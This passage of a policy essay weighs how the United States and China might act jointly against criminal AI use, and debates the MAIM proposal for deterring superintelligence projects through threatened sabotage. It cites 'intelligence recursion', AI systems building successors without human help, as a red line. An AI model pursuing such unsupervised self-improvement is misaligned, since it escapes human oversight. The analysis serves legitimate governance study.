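AI programmes can also hide in ways that nuclear programmes cannot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, and training methods that spread work across many sites, to eventually reduce the need for large data centres. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say repeated sabotage could stop working altogether as each side uses up its methods and the other strengthens its defences.

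Before an operation, the two powers should consider how much information they could lose, because a target that goes into hiding is harder to watch. If the target is a state, they should combine pressure with an offer, because a government that expects more attacks whatever it does has a strong reason to speed up its work.

### How other countries would see it

The United States and China have the leading AI companies, so a joint effort to stop others from acquiring dangerous models could look like a way to preserve their lead. Some scholars openly recommend something close to that. Jane Vaynman, who developed the collusion theory of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty with Andrew Coe, and Tristan Volpe now propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. The proposal is narrower than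 its name suggests, but few governments outside the cartel would welcome it. China itself argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

The nuclear treaty shows how long such resentment can last. India never joined, and its officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

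Developing countries have practical worries as well. If the powers treat the most capable models as dangerous, poorer countries could lose access to tools they need for medicine and software, while companies in the two powers keep them. Their hosting firms would also bear the costs of raids on rented servers. More countries are hosting large data centres, and these sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A country that hosts American chips would not want China to have a recognised right to sabotage them.

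The usual reply is that developing countries also face AI-enabled crime, often with weaker defences. In 2016 North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware group shut down its tax and customs systems. These countries would benefit if someone stopped such groups.

The reply is true, but it doesn't give the two powers permission to act. A government can want the gang gone but fear the precedent more. The powers would be more persuasive if they shared warnings and software fixes with every affected country at the same time, let other states sit on the panel that reviews each operation, and paid hosting firms for their losses. They would also have to restrict their own companies' most dangerous models by the same test they apply to everyone else's.

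### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Some writers want the United States and China to use the threat of sabotage against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

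The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. The main example of a red line in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage even if nobody recommends it, because no state could trust a rival with such power. They therefore propose making the threats less dangerous through measures such as agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and inspections.

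Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They find that MAIM lacks a clear red line, a visible threat, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three points uncertain, including whether sabotage would work. A state could also approach the red line in steps too small to seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is preventive, so it doesn't depend on surviving an attack or identifying the attacker. This answers part of the objection, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out. But once sabotage has happened, the conflict is harder to stop if the victim doesn't know who was responsible. A victim that blamed the wrong country could retaliate against an innocent state, and a third party could start a fight between two others by sabotaging one of them.

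The critics also doubt that a rival could see the line being crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He also thinks recursion might go too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that red lines can be vague at first, just as nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response.

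The vague line around the power grid is a weak comparison, because turning off a country's electricity is obvious. AI companies automate their research gradually, so a rival would have to judge from outside how much automation was too much. A published, measurable limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, would help more than ambiguity, but it would require the inspections that MAIM is supposed to make possible.

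Abecassis's strongest argument is that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, since developers can restart from a saved copy. In the war games he has seen, which he admits were few, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other and both kept making progress. If delay is not enough, a state has to threaten broader punishment, which raises the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even limited sabotage shows how seriously a state takes the matter, forces its rival to spend money on defence, and steers the rival towards less dangerous methods.

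They may be right about projects whose leaders are undecided. A government that expects to lose everything if its rival finishes first would probably protect its data centres instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that once cyberattacks no longer worked against those centres, only missiles would be left. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced model was inside. Wildeford and Delaney add that the saboteur can be deterred too, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

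MAIM also conflicts with keeping models from criminals. Barnett and Scher note that it requires security strong enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere. As AI makes criminals better at breaking in, there may be no level of security that stops them but still lets in a foreign intelligence service. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, describes stealing a rival's weights as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries, but the theft would also create another copy that could leak.

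Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race creates much of this danger, and that states will consider sabotage with or without a theory of it. For that reason alone, talks about red lines and ways to avoid misunderstanding are worthwhile. But the two powers can hold these talks without endorsing sabotage. Endorsing it would make it harder for them to cooperate against the gang, because each would have to wonder whether the other's help was preparation for an attack on its own laboratories.

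### Whether permission to sabotage can exclude the partners

A joint operation without the host's consent would rest on the same idea as MAIM, that a sufficiently dangerous use of AI justifies breaking into someone else's computers. If the United States and China established that idea, it could soon be applied to them, because their companies build the most capable models and a rule based on danger would cover those companies before it covered most gangs. They could avoid this with a rule that applied only to other countries, but those countries might then break into American and Chinese servers on the same grounds.

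The two powers could promise not to sabotage each other's laboratories. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the similar problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties: the gains from breaking a promise may grow until they outweigh any penalty agreed today, and leaders may change their minds or lose office. Both would also weaken a promise against sabotage. A government that suddenly feared falling behind for good might break the promise and accept the damage to its reputation.

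Patell and Guest think the most reliable promises are those a state has made itself unable to break. A state is unlikely to manage this with cyber sabotage, because it can't prove that it has given up its access to a rival's networks. They also argue that partial reassurance can be useful, since it may only have to keep a rival from becoming afraid enough to attack. The United States and China could, for example, promise in writing not to sabotage each other's laboratories and agree that any breach would end their cooperation against criminals. That would give each side somewhat more to lose from sabotage, but the agreement probably would not hold in a serious crisis.

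A rule that requires the host government's consent to sabotage solves most of the problem. It protects American and Chinese laboratories just as it protects servers in any other country, since neither government would consent to sabotage of its own companies. Other states could accept the rule because it gives the two powers no special rights.

The drawback is that the powers could not enter servers in a country that refuses permission. This matters little in the server case, because the gang can move within days anyway, but it would matter much more if thieves held the only copy of a model that could help make a pathogen. The powers could then plead necessity, explain themselves publicly and pay for the damage. They would still be admitting that they had broken a rule, but this would set a weaker precedent than claiming that the rule did not apply.
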